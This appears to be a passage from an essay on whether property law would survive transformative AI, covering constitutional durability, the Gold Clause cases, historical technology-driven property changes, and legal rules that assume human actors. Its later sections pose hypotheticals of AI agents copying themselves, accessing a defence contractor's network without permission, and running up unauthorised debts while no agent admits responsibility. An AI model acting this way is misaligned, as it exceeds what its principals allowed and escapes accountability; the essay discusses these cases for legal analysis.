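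Cox also argued that interest rates are a poor test of trust. Lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less, because a higher rate only gives him more reason to default. Judged by the amount lent, the change is large, since England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and £29.6 million by 1715.

Cox's figures are good evidence that the Revolution changed public borrowing, but much weaker evidence that it made private property more secure. If Clark is right, houses and farms were probably fairly secure already. Koyama sees the settlement's real achievement as a solid coalition of elites who broadly agreed about religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown. On any of these accounts, the king kept his promises because the people who wanted him to keep them could make trouble for him if he didn't.

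Koyama gives an earlier example of owners whom a ruler could not safely cross. Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, and the Crown sold most of their land. His daughter Mary wanted to return England to the Catholic Church, but by then the land belonged to many owners, great and small, with good titles, and she couldn't take it back without violating their rights. Koyama and his co-authors found that opposition to her religious policy was stronger in places where the monasteries had owned more. The monks had also held good titles but had far less power to defend them.

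### How long constitutions last

Lawmakers put the promises they most want to keep in constitutions, but most constitutions don't last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force. The Dominican Republic had written 29. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years.

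Hanson's savers need their rights to last about a century. If half of all constitutions failed every nineteen years, about 3 in 100 would last that long. Constitutions in democracies last longer, averaging 43 years according to the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, whom Leviton interviewed in *Made to Be Broken*. At a constant risk of failure, about one in ten of those would survive a century. The risk isn't constant, so these figures are a rough guide.

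Property law often outlasts the constitution above it. France has replaced its constitution a dozen times or more since 1791, but its Civil Code has defined ownership in the same words since 1804. Even a new constitution usually resembles the old one to some extent. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced. The correlation was 0.98 when a country only amended its constitution.

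In their account, a constitution is at risk when a leader wants more power than it allows. Wars and other crises make the temptation stronger, but the leader may hold back if others seem likely to punish a breach. If he goes ahead, he can either amend the constitution by its own procedure or throw it out, and he is more likely to amend it if the procedure is easy. In their data, constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet commissioned to serve his dictatorship, survived the return to democracy with significant amendments.

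The US Constitution is an apparent exception, since it is both old and very hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues observe that Supreme Court judges have adapted it to modern life by filling in its vague wording, which has given Americans a good deal of flexibility without changing the text.

Flexibility is risky for people whose safety depends on one particular rule. A leader who can easily amend the constitution has less reason to abolish it, but he can also easily remove the clause that protects them.

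### The promise of gold

In the 1930s, the American legal system broke a firm promise and continued to function. Since the nineteenth century, lenders worried about the value of paper money had used gold clauses, in which the borrower promised to repay in gold coin of the standard weight at the time of the loan, or its equivalent. By 1933 these clauses were standard in railway, city and government bonds.

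Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, in the middle of a banking crisis. In April he ordered people to hand over most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce. In June Congress declared gold clauses contrary to public policy and let debtors repay in ordinary currency, dollar for dollar. The following January the government raised the price of gold to $35. A borrower who had promised $1,000 in gold coin would have owed $1,693 if the clause had still held.

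Bondholders sued, and the Supreme Court decided the Gold Clause Cases in February 1935. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, the holder of a railway bond demanded $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon, its value in gold. He lost five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "contracts, however express, cannot fetter the constitutional authority of the Congress", which included authority over money. He also thought the economy would suffer if debtors had to pay $1.69 for every dollar they owed while the fares, taxes and prices they collected had not risen to match.

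The government's own bonds were a harder case. John Perry held a $10,000 Liberty Bond, which the Treasury had sold to pay for the First World War, and he claimed $16,931.25. Eight of the nine justices thought that Congress had no power to cancel the government's promise, but Perry got nothing extra because five justices held that he had shown no loss. They reasoned that by then he couldn't lawfully have kept the gold coins or sold them abroad, and that his dollars bought about as much as before. That August Congress withdrew its consent to further suits of this kind, starting in the new year.

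On paper, the bondholders had strong legal protection. They had an express promise, the Fifth Amendment, a clause in the Fourteenth Amendment that upholds the public debt, and judges whom the president couldn't dismiss. But Roosevelt had drafted a speech announcing that he would not carry out a ruling against the government. If the justices had ruled for the bondholders, nobody would have enforced the judgment.

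The outcome was milder than it sounds. Consumer prices in 1935 were still about a fifth lower than in 1929, so creditors repaid in paper dollars could often buy more with the money than when they lent it. The courts stayed open, people kept trading bonds, and the Treasury kept borrowing at low interest rates. In 1977 Congress again allowed gold clauses in new contracts.

If the justices had enforced every clause, many debtors might have gone bankrupt, and a president might have openly defied the Supreme Court. Giving up one rule probably helped the institution survive. The Leeds couple could take some comfort from that, but their pension depends on particular promises, which a government would be likely to give up in an emergency.

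### Why Apple obeys the law

The long survival of American law gives Patel hope about AI. He argues that people who wrote laws in the 1780s did not expect their descendants to govern multinational companies with supply chains that employ millions, yet the US government still governs Apple without much trouble. If institutions could adapt that much, he sees no reason to assume that very intelligent machines would refuse to live under them.

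Apple's history is good evidence that a legal institution can last, but much weaker evidence that its rules do. The US Constitution doesn't mention corporations. Later legislators wrote the company, competition and securities laws that Apple must follow, and judges adapted older ideas about contract and property to businesses nobody had imagined in 1789.

Replying to Patel in a comment on the essay, Kulveit wrote that labour's share of national income has not changed for more than a century. He argued that a government needs people as its base of power because they are the dominant factor in the economy. Transformative AI would remove that need, and the state might then stop serving them. He added that he could think of few or no groups that had lost all their economic power and kept their political power.

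Labour's share of American income has fallen somewhat in recent decades, but it is still more than half, so his point still holds. It also fits what happened in England. William III put up with Parliament's time limits because Parliament controlled the taxes he needed for his war. If he had owned machines that could pay for an army, or serve as one, Parliament's threat to let his taxes lapse would have worried him much less.

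Kulveit's reply concerns the state, but Apple has its own reasons to obey the law. It needs courts to protect its patents, enforce its suppliers' contracts and settle disputes with rivals. American police can also arrest its managers and seize much of its property. An AI system that ran an ordinary business could be in a similar position. It would want clear titles and enforceable contracts, and it might lose both if it seized someone's house. The legal devices could restrain that system even if it had no regard for people, so long as it still needed the courts and couldn't easily replace them with its own.

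An AI system that didn't need the courts would be restrained only if someone else were able and willing to stop it. The same has always been true of governments. Georgia's officials kept a missionary in prison for months after the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), a case about Cherokee land. Lawmakers could write new entrenched guarantees for human owners, and these might well help judges and officials act together to defend those owners. But a judge who strikes down the confiscation of a house still needs someone strong enough to enforce the ruling.

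## When has new technology forced property law to change?

Precedent and entrenchment slow changes to property law, but lawmakers and judges have still rewritten its rules whenever a new machine made the old ones too costly or absurd. Patel finds this adaptation reassuring. Woodruff (2010) goes further, arguing that property can last as an institution only if its rules regularly change, so a promise never to change them would not make owners secure. If he is right, the couple in Leeds should expect the rules behind their house and pension to change too, and would want to know who usually bears the loss and whether that person is compensated.

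### How beavers came to have owners

*Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) gives the best-known explanation of why new property rights appear. It starts from externalities, which are harms or benefits to other people that a person ignores because bargaining over them would cost too much. Ownership can make people take these effects into account. Someone who shares a wood with his village bears only a small part of the loss if he cuts it down too fast, while a sole owner bears all of it. But ownership is also expensive, because someone has to mark the boundaries, keep out trespassers and settle disputes. Demsetz argued that new property rights develop when the gains from ownership exceed these costs, usually because new technology or new markets have changed the gains or the costs.

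His main example was the fur trade around Quebec. The Montagnais, an indigenous people now usually called the Innu, had hunted mainly for food and the few furs their families needed. A hunter who killed too many beavers left fewer for everyone else, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. A Jesuit missionary who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them described nothing like private land. Then European traders began buying pelts, and hunters killed far more animals. By 1723, according to an anonymous account, hunters were marking off their grounds by carving their crests into trees, and by the middle of the century these territories were fairly stable. Some families on the Labrador Peninsula hunted over a different quarter of their territory each year and kept a tract in the middle as a reserve.

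Suppose a group loses 20 pelts a year to overhunting, while marking and guarding separate territories would cost it the equivalent of ten knives. If a pelt trades for a tenth of a knife, the lost pelts are worth only two knives, and the group does better to leave the land open. If traders later offer a whole knife for each pelt, the lost pelts are worth 20 knives, and the group does better to divide the land. Demsetz thought his theory also explained why people on the plains of the Southwest did not divide up their hunting land. They had no animals as valuable as beaver, and grazing herds would have wandered across any boundary.

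Wyman (2005), in *From Fur to Fish*, reports that anthropologists still disagree about whether the fur trade in Quebec produced the family territories or families already had them when Europeans arrived. The theory is easier to check against changes documented in court judgments and parliamentary records.

### Printing

For about 150 years, the right to print a book in England came mainly from a guild. A member of the Stationers' Company, which the Crown incorporated in 1557, could enter a title in the company's register and claim the sole right to print it for ever. The Licensing Act 1662 backed these rights until it lapsed in 1695.

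By 1700, the printing press had made the right to stop rivals from reprinting a book valuable, much as Demsetz's theory would suggest. A scribe who copied a book by hand did nearly as much work as the scribe before him, and produced only one copy. A printer's main expense was setting the type, and each extra sheet cost little after that. A rival could wait to see which books sold well, then reprint those without paying the authors or losing money on the failures.

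In December 1709 a group of leading stationers asked the House of Commons to protect them from such reprints. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) traces how MPs rewrote the resulting bill. The first draft spoke of an author's "undoubted Property" in his books and set no time limit. MPs removed that phrase, changed the title from "securing" the property to "vesting" it, and made the right temporary. Under the Statute of Anne (1710), owners of books already in print had the sole right to print them for 21 more years. For new books the right lasted 14 years, then returned to the author for another 14 if he was still alive. Anyone could now own the right, including people outside the company.

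Statutory protection for old books ran out in 1731, but London booksellers went on claiming to own them. They argued that the statute had only added penalties to a property right that authors already had at common law, the law that English judges develop case by case. The Court of King's Bench agreed in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769), a dispute over *The Seasons* by the poet James Thomson, who had died in 1748. Five years later Alexander Donaldson, a Scottish bookseller, asked the House of Lords to lift an injunction that stopped him printing the same poem. The Lords ruled for him, which ended perpetual copyright in published books.

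Whether the booksellers lost property that day depends on why the Lords ruled as they did. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*, disputes the usual account, which is that authors had once held a perpetual right and the 1710 statute replaced it. He finds that seven of the eleven judges who advised the Lords thought the common law recognised copyright, and that six of those seven thought it had survived the statute. But the Lords didn't have to follow this advice, and four of the five peers who spoke the next day rejected the common-law right. If the majority agreed with those four, the perpetual right that booksellers had traded for decades had never existed in law, and the ruling took no property from them.

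The booksellers had paid for their copyrights, and within a week they asked Parliament for relief. *The Booksellers' Bill 1774* (Johnson, 2022) examines their evidence. A clerk testified that booksellers had spent £49,981 on copyrights at their trade auctions since 1755, but this figure included resales. If one bookseller sells a copyright for £5 and the buyer resells it for £6, the sales total £11, but only the last buyer can lose money, and at most £6. Donaldson replied that buyers often made back eight, ten or even twenty times what they had paid, though Johnson treats those multiples as speculation. The booksellers also had little proof of title. One claimed a share of William Camden's *Britannia* but admitted that he had never seen a document transferring it.

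The House of Commons passed a bill that would have given the booksellers another 14 years of copyright, but it failed in the Lords. They got no other compensation, although the 1710 statute had given an earlier generation 21 years to adjust. In 1775 the universities of Oxford and Cambridge asked Parliament for a perpetual copyright in books that authors had given them, and Parliament granted it in little over a month. Peers evidently objected more to booksellers having a perpetual right than to the right itself. Parliament wrote the new rule 234 years after William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, and the courts took another 64 years to settle what it meant.

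### Water mills

At common law, a man whose dam flooded his neighbour's meadow committed a wrong. The neighbour could sue each time it happened, and in some circumstances could break the dam himself. A miller who wanted a bigger pond therefore needed the consent of everyone whose land it would cover.

Water mills were an old technology, but they were scarce in colonial Massachusetts, and farmers needed them to grind grain. In 1713 the legislature passed a mill act that let mill owners flood other people's land if they paid for the damage, and it passed a new version in 1796. By then New England had begun to build cotton mills, which needed larger dams and served distant customers. The owners of these mills relied on the same law.

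Under these acts a jury assessed the yearly damage and the mill owner paid it. In *Stowell v. Flagg* (1814) the state's highest court held that the flooded owner had no other remedy, so he couldn't bring an ordinary lawsuit or interfere with the dam. Chief Justice Isaac Parker applied the act with little enthusiasm because he suspected that legislators had carelessly copied it from colonial times, when mills were worth more relative to farmland.

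The farmers had lost a right to refuse but kept a right to compensation. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explained the difference in a 1972 article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. A property rule gives an owner the right to refuse, so she can keep others out until they offer a price she accepts. A liability rule gives her only a right to compensation, so she must allow the intrusion and accept the amount a court sets.

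Suppose a dam would earn a mill owner $1,000 but flood a farmer's meadow, costing her $200 in lost hay. If the farmer can refuse, she can bargain for any price between $200 and $1,000, but if she can only claim compensation, she gets $200. She gets $200 even if her parents are buried in the meadow and she wouldn't have sold it for any price.

The right to refuse can also stop useful projects. Suppose instead that the dam would flood ten meadows and cost each farmer $50. The total damage is $500, so the mill owner could pay everyone in full and still come out $500 ahead. But if each farmer holds out for $150, the mill owner would have to pay $1,500 and won't build the dam. Economists call this the holdout problem, and it gets worse as the number of property owners grows.

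The legal historian Morton Horwitz was more critical of the mill acts in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977). He argued that American judges and legislators reshaped the law in this period to favour entrepreneurs, and that the mill acts made farmers bear part of the cost of industry. This gave mill owners a subsidy without legislatures having to raise taxes. Because they paid yearly, mill owners also didn't need the full price of the land up front. Horwitz thought it was especially revealing that the acts were extended from gristmills, which had to serve the local public, to private factories.

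Historians and lawyers have disputed the subsidy thesis on several grounds. Gary Schwartz read nineteenth-century accident cases from New Hampshire and California and reported in 1981 that judges there had been fairly hard on industry. His evidence bears more on Horwitz's general thesis than on mills. Richard Epstein defended some mill acts in *Takings* (1985) as a forced exchange that could leave both sides better off. New Hampshire made mill owners pay 150% of the assessed damage, which would give the farmer in the first example $300. The US Supreme Court upheld that statute in 1885.

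Horwitz and Epstein could both be right, but about different states. In Massachusetts, a farmer whose loss the jury valued correctly was no poorer than before the dam, but she got none of the mill's profit and had no say in whether her meadow was flooded. *Stowell v. Flagg* came about a century after the first mill act, but only about two decades after Samuel Slater's water-powered cotton mill opened in neighbouring Rhode Island.

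### Aircraft

Lawyers used to say that whoever owned the soil owned everything above it, up to the heavens. This rule did little harm before people could fly. But under this rule, an aeroplane crossing the country would trespass on thousands of properties, and getting permission from every owner would be impractical. Congress dealt with most of the problem in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the public a right to fly above the minimum safe altitudes that officials prescribed.

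That left open what happened lower down, where planes take off and land. Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport at Greensboro, North Carolina, which the army and navy began to use in 1942. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Causby* (1946), four-engined bombers came in along a glide path that crossed the farm 83 feet above the ground, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Some flew so low that they blew old leaves off the trees. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as six to ten in one day and about 150 in all. The Causbys lost sleep and had to give up the business, although only 4 per cent of take-offs and 7 per cent of landings used the runway on that path.

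The government argued that the flights fell under the public right to fly, and that landowners didn't own air they had never occupied. Justice William Douglas agreed that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", because every transcontinental flight would otherwise expose the operator to countless lawsuits. But he held that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as he can occupy or use, since without it he couldn't put up a building or even a fence. Minimum altitudes then ranged from 300 to 1,000 feet, so planes at 83 feet were below the public airspace. He concluded that flights over private land are a taking if they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly and immediately with the owner's use of the land.

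Air & Space Magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* reports that Douglas's colleagues had expected a narrower opinion. Justice Hugo Black dissented because he didn't want the courts to fix such matters in the Constitution. He thought the noise and glare might amount to an ordinary civil wrong, and that Congress should be free to adjust owners' rights as aviation grew. A dissenting judge in the lower court had been less sympathetic, observing that farmers' chickens also had to get used to the noise of a tractor starting in the next shed.

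The Supreme Court sent the case back for a finding on exactly what the government had taken. In the Court of Claims' *Causby v. United States* (1948), Judge Whitaker described it as a right to fly between 83 and 365 feet above the farm. The upper limit was the 300-foot minimum plus the height of the tallest object on the property. The court awarded the Causbys $1,435 plus 4 per cent annual interest from June 1942, about $320 by the date of judgment. The military had stopped the flights by then.

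Whitaker admitted that anyone could now fly at 366 feet without paying, so the Causbys couldn't build a skyscraper. He saw only the remotest chance that they would want to, and did not decide how the law would treat a real one. Every other landowner in the country had also lost the upper air without compensation from Congress, though few could have used it. Congress changed the rule within 23 years of the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903, and the Supreme Court settled the main exception within 43.

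### Radio

Under the Radio Act of 1912, Americans needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce to transmit by radio, but the secretary had to give one to every qualified applicant. When regular broadcasting began in 1920, there was plenty of room on the airwaves. Within a few years, stations in the big cities were close enough in frequency to drown each other out, and Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, kept them apart by assigning wavelengths and hours.

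In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had no power to restrict radio stations' frequencies or hours. The case concerned a Chicago station that he had limited to two hours a week and that had moved to a better frequency without permission. After the Attorney General's office agreed with the ruling in July, some stations changed frequency or raised their power, and more than 200 new ones went on the air over the next several months. In many places listeners heard mostly whistles and overlapping voices.

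In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* (November 1926), Judge Francis Wilson used the common law to resolve a dispute between two radio stations. The *Chicago Tribune* owned WGN, and a station in the suburb of Oak Park had moved to a nearby frequency and was interfering with it. Wilson held that WGN had acquired a right by using its frequency first and building an audience there. He compared this to the rule in dry western states that gives the first person to use a stream a better claim than later arrivals. He ordered the Oak Park station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from WGN's frequency.

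Congress did not want broadcasters to acquire property this way. In December 1926 it required anyone who wanted a licence to sign away any claim against the United States to a wavelength, even one based on earlier use. The Radio Act of February 1927 set up a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant licences for up to three years as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required. A broadcaster could apply for renewal but kept no right to the wavelength once the licence ended.

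Stations that the new commission closed or moved to worse frequencies lost the most. The owners of WMBB, near Chicago, kept broadcasting after the commission refused to renew their licence in 1928, and argued that the government had taken their property without compensation. Federal courts rejected the claim. The commission favoured large broadcasters with expensive equipment when it gave out the clearest frequencies. It made these decisions about six years after regular broadcasts began.

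The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that Congress had misdiagnosed the cause of radio interference. He thought stations interfered with each other because nobody owned the frequencies, and that land would be just as chaotic if anyone could build on any plot. He proposed that the government define rights to use frequencies and sell them to the highest bidders, who could then trade them. When he explained this to the Federal Communications Commission that year, a commissioner's first question was whether it was all a big joke. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and companies have since paid very large sums for licences, though the licences still don't formally make them owners.

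Thomas Hazlett, another economist, later argued that the courts were already solving the problem in 1926. In his view, established broadcasters wanted fewer competitors, politicians wanted influence over a powerful medium, and the Radio Act served both. One temporary order from a state judge is weak evidence that courts could have resolved interference nationwide. But Hazlett's account explains why Congress hurried to make broadcasters sign waivers. If judges elsewhere had followed Wilson, Congress might have had to compensate stations for frequencies it wanted to reassign.

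### Digital tokens

English law had long divided personal property (roughly everything except land) into two kinds. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), a judge declared that all personal things were either in possession, meaning someone could physically hold them, or in action, meaning someone could enforce them through the courts. According to *Beyond Thing 1 and Thing 2*, law students learned this division for almost 140 years.

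A bitcoin is an entry in a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. Its holder controls it with a private key, which is a long secret number. She can't hold it in her hand, and unlike a share in a company, it doesn't give her a claim against anyone, so it fits neither of the law's traditional categories of personal property. A thief who copied her key and moved her bitcoins could therefore argue that he had taken nothing the law called property.

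English judges have been willing to treat crypto tokens as property. Money Guide's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* starts this line of cases with *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), in which hackers locked a Canadian insurance company's computers and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The company's own insurer paid about $950,000, and investigators traced most of the coins to an exchange. The judge held that bitcoin could be property and ordered the coins frozen, though this was at an early stage of the case and he had not heard full argument from the other side. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court reached a similar conclusion about another token, Tether, after a full trial.

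Parliament then confirmed what the judges had done. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended a statute confirming that a "third" category of property exists (Law Commission, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*). It published a draft in July 2024. The government introduced a bill that September (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*), and it became law on 2 December 2025. The Act took effect the same day and contains only one substantive provision (Yang, 2025, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*).

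The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which applies to England, Wales and Northern Ireland, provides that a thing "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it fits neither old category. The Act doesn't declare that bitcoins or any other tokens are property. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it leaves judges free to develop rules that suit such assets gradually, as is usual in the common law. Judges therefore still have to decide which tokens qualify and what should happen when an honest buyer pays for stolen ones.

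Recognising cryptocurrency as property took no one's title away, but some people with competing claims did lose out. Cryptopia, a New Zealand cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2019 after hackers stole from it. The next year, a New Zealand judge ruled that the remaining tokens were property and that the company had held them on trust for its customers. This put the customers ahead of the company's other creditors, who got no compensation. Bitcoin began in January 2009, and English judges took almost eleven years to call it property, while Parliament took almost seventeen.

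### Who gets the new rights

Demsetz's theory broadly fits these cases. Each technology made some resource more valuable or more crowded, and lawmakers or judges then changed the rules. The theory fits radio less neatly, since Congress chose licences when private ownership was available. Demsetz allowed for this by saying that communities differ in their taste for private and state ownership, but this allowance makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

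Wyman mainly criticizes Demsetz for never explaining how a society gets from the old rules to the new ones. He assumed that people who would gain from a new right somehow agree to create it. A market trade needs the consent of everyone directly affected, but a legislature can change people's rights without consulting them, so Wyman thinks the outcome depends on how the gains and losses are divided among influential groups. She studies American coastal fishing, where tradable catch quotas have been slow to develop since the country extended its control to 200 miles offshore in 1976.

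Banner (2002), in *Transitions between Property Regimes*, adds that changing the rules is itself likely to be expensive, so a society may never adopt a better system. Alston and Mueller (2022), in *Property Rights in Historical Political Economy*, argue that most countries keep property rights that hold back growth, even though changing them would make those countries richer overall. Atiram (2022), in *Between Racially Restrictive Covenants and Indian Beaver Hunting*, objects that preferring efficiency is itself a value judgement.

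Demsetz acknowledged part of the difficulty. He argued that if people can bargain freely at no cost, resources end up in their best use whoever owns them at the start, but the initial ownership affects how wealth is distributed. In one of his examples, a firm must take account of the cost of labour whether it hires free workers or owns slaves who can offer to buy their freedom. The two arrangements may be equally efficient in his sense, but everyone would care which one they were born into. The couple in Leeds have a similar interest in who holds the rights, because machines might develop excellent new rules for land and electricity without giving the couple any land or electricity.

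### The five cases compared

| Technology | Old rule | New rule | Who lost | Compensation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Perpetual right to print | Copyright for a fixed term | London booksellers | None, apart from 21 years' notice | 234 years to the statute, 298 to the final ruling |
| Water mills | Neighbours could refuse flooding | Neighbours could claim yearly damages | Farmers near the dams | Yes, as a jury assessed it | About 20 years from the first water-powered cotton mill |
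| Aircraft | Ownership up to the sky | Public right to fly above a safe height | Landowners | Only for low and frequent flights | 23 years to the Act, 43 to the ruling |
| Radio | Licences for all qualified applicants | Temporary licences at a commission's discretion | Stations it moved or closed | None | About 6 years |
| Digital tokens | Two kinds of personal property | A third kind is possible | Rival claimants, such as creditors | None | 11 years to the first ruling, 17 to the Act |

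Property survived as an institution in all five cases, but its rules changed each time, and some owners lost what they held. When aircraft arrived, landowners kept nearly everything they could use, and token holdings became more secure. Farmers in Massachusetts sometimes lost their meadows but received what a jury decided they were worth. Booksellers and some broadcasters lost valuable assets outright.

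Compensation mostly went to people whose land was visibly damaged and whose ownership nobody disputed. The booksellers and broadcasters got nothing because lawmakers or judges decided that they had never owned what they claimed. A clause that forbids taking property without compensation doesn't help much against that argument. The couple's house resembles the Causbys' farm, so they might expect payment if a new technology ruined it. Their pension is a more complicated legal creation, and a future legislature could more easily decide that they had never been entitled to so much.

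Owners were most likely to lose the right to refuse where many of them could each block something valuable, such as a dam or a flight path. Transformative AI could create many more such projects, and lawmakers might respond by letting developers take land at a price set by a court. Owners would then depend on the court to set a fair price.

In every case, people on both sides could use the courts and the legislature. Booksellers from London and Edinburgh sent rival petitions to Parliament, farmers whose land was flooded could ask for a jury, and a couple who kept chickens sued the US government over flights by wartime bombers and won. The losers also remained voters, customers or business partners of the winners. The hunting families in Demsetz's example had carefully marked trees to show which land was theirs, but they had no such standing with the colonial governments that later disposed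 of it.

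## Which legal rules assume that everyone involved is human?

Printing presses and aircraft changed what people could own, but nobody had to decide whether those machines could own things themselves. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can already buy things on people's behalf, and some scholars want to let them hold property. This gives people who doubt that current legal rules will last a more specific argument than Kulveit's about power. Many of these rules work only because everyone they apply to has a single body, eventually dies and can do only so much in a day. Lawmakers might have to rewrite them even if the AI systems were friendly and the courts stayed strong.

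Several provisions of the US Copyright Act assume that an author is human, as a federal appeals court in Washington pointed out in 2025. The court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system as its author. The judges noted that the Act treats an author as someone who can own property, sign a transfer, have a home country, and die leaving a widow or children (Wolters Kluwer, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). According to the law firm Finnegan, they thought that no single provision was decisive but that the Act as a whole required a human author. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

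Thaler had already lost a similar case about patents. The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual" and uses the words "himself" and "herself", which judges took to mean a human being, according to Mondaq's *AI As A Tool, Not A Legal Actor*. Both rulings interpret statutes that Congress could amend. They also leave open how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI, as The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out. But a picture that a machine makes entirely by itself has no copyright owner in the United States, so anyone may copy it. If machines came to make most films and software this way, the companies in the Leeds couple's pension fund might own much less than their shareholders expect.

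### One body and one name

A British voter gets one vote, and a clerk can enforce the limit by crossing the voter's name off a list. Banks check a customer's passport before they open an account. If a British bank fails, a compensation scheme repays each saver up to £120,000. An AI system that counted as a saver and had £120 million could make a thousand copies of itself, give each one £120,000 and insure the whole sum. If the bank then failed, other banks, and indirectly their customers, would have to cover the loss.

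*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's AI and bring in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the open-source agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Those agents no longer exist, and no company or agent will admit to the decision. It isn't clear whether the assistant and its copies should count as one suspect or eighteen.

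Arbel and colleagues think a court would need two kinds of information. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to the person behind it. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting AI agent with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They doubt that thin identity is enough on its own, because people who use AI agents can't foresee or watch everything the agents do. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee murdered someone, but could never punish the employee.

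### Owners who die

When someone in Britain dies, the government usually taxes what they leave above £325,000 at 40 per cent. An owner who never died would never owe it. Other rules stop the dead from controlling property for too long. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift in a trust had to take effect, if it ever did, within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. A trust that could use a machine's life instead might never reach its deadline. An Irish judge, ruling in 1932 on money left for the care of some dogs, held that only human lives counted, not those of animals or trees.

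When Peter Thellusson, a rich merchant, died in 1797, he left most of his fortune to grow untouched until every male descendant alive at his death had died. Some people feared that the fund would come to hold a large part of the country's wealth, and in 1800 Parliament limited how long anyone could let a fund accumulate. Parliament has since set a flat limit of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales, which would work equally well for machines. But an AI system that lived for centuries and spent little could accumulate the kind of fortune Thellusson wanted without making a will.

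### How much one person can do

Copyright law gives authors a long monopoly on the assumption that writing takes time. In 2020 two American programmers announced that they had generated more than 68 billion short melodies, every possible one within certain limits. They tried to put the melodies in the public domain so that songwriters could use them freely, but someone else could have tried to claim them all. Patent law has a similar weakness because it requires that an invention not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If that person's ordinary tools include an AI that can solve most problems in an afternoon, very few inventions will qualify.

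Courts rely on people being too busy or too poor to sue over everything. An agent that filed one lawsuit a minute would file 525,600 a year, more than all the civil suits usually filed in American federal trial courts. At the present fee of $405 each, the filings would cost about $213 million, which a large company could afford. Judges could raise the fee, but a fee high enough to deter a well-funded agent would also deter the Leeds couple from suing over their pension. The couple would have the same rights, but enforcing them would cost more if the fee rose or take years longer if it didn't.

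### Something to lose

Prison frightens people because their years are limited. Ten years is an eighth of an eighty-year life, but a machine switched off for ten years could resume without having aged. Bankruptcy law also takes human needs into account. In England, a bankrupt person usually keeps basic household goods and is freed from most debts after a year, because they still have to live. An ageless borrower with the same right could repeatedly run up debts and have them cancelled.

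Fines look more promising. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system needs money, energy and computing power whatever its goals are, so the threat of losing them should influence it even if it doesn't care about the law. This argument seems right for a system that plans years ahead and expects to keep what it earns. It is less convincing for an agent that expects to be deleted tomorrow, or one that could gain more from a single crime than any court could recover.

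### A thousand copies of one buyer

Suppose a woman in Ohio runs a small software business and lets an AI agent buy its supplies from an account holding $100,000. The agent then becomes a thousand agents, which all have the account password and remember being the original. Each orders $500 worth of computing time on credit, so the business owes $500,000 and has only $100,000 to pay it.

Under present law, the money in the account clearly belongs to the woman because she is the bank's customer. The copies own nothing because the law treats them as tools. Whether she owes the debts depends on how the copies came about. If she told the agent to copy itself, she most likely owes the full $500,000. If a thief copied it, she can argue that she never authorised the orders, and the suppliers will have to find the thief. The case is hardest if the agent copied itself to finish her work sooner. The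 suppliers will argue that she gave it the power to buy and that they couldn't tell one copy from another. She will reply that she authorised only one buyer, and judges have few precedents for deciding this.

A bill pending in her state, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would credit the person responsible for an AI system's "development, deployment, or operation" with everything the system earns or manages. The developer, deployer and operator could be three different people. The bill would also make the owner or user who directed the AI responsible for harm it causes, and would void any attempt to hold the AI itself liable. Some person or company would therefore be responsible for the copies, but a court might still have to decide which one.

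If the law had let the agent own the account in its own name, a judge could treat the original as the sole owner. The other 999 would then have no money and would owe $499,500 between them. The original might also be hard to identify. Moving a program to another computer usually means copying it and deleting the old version, so the "original" might itself be a copy.

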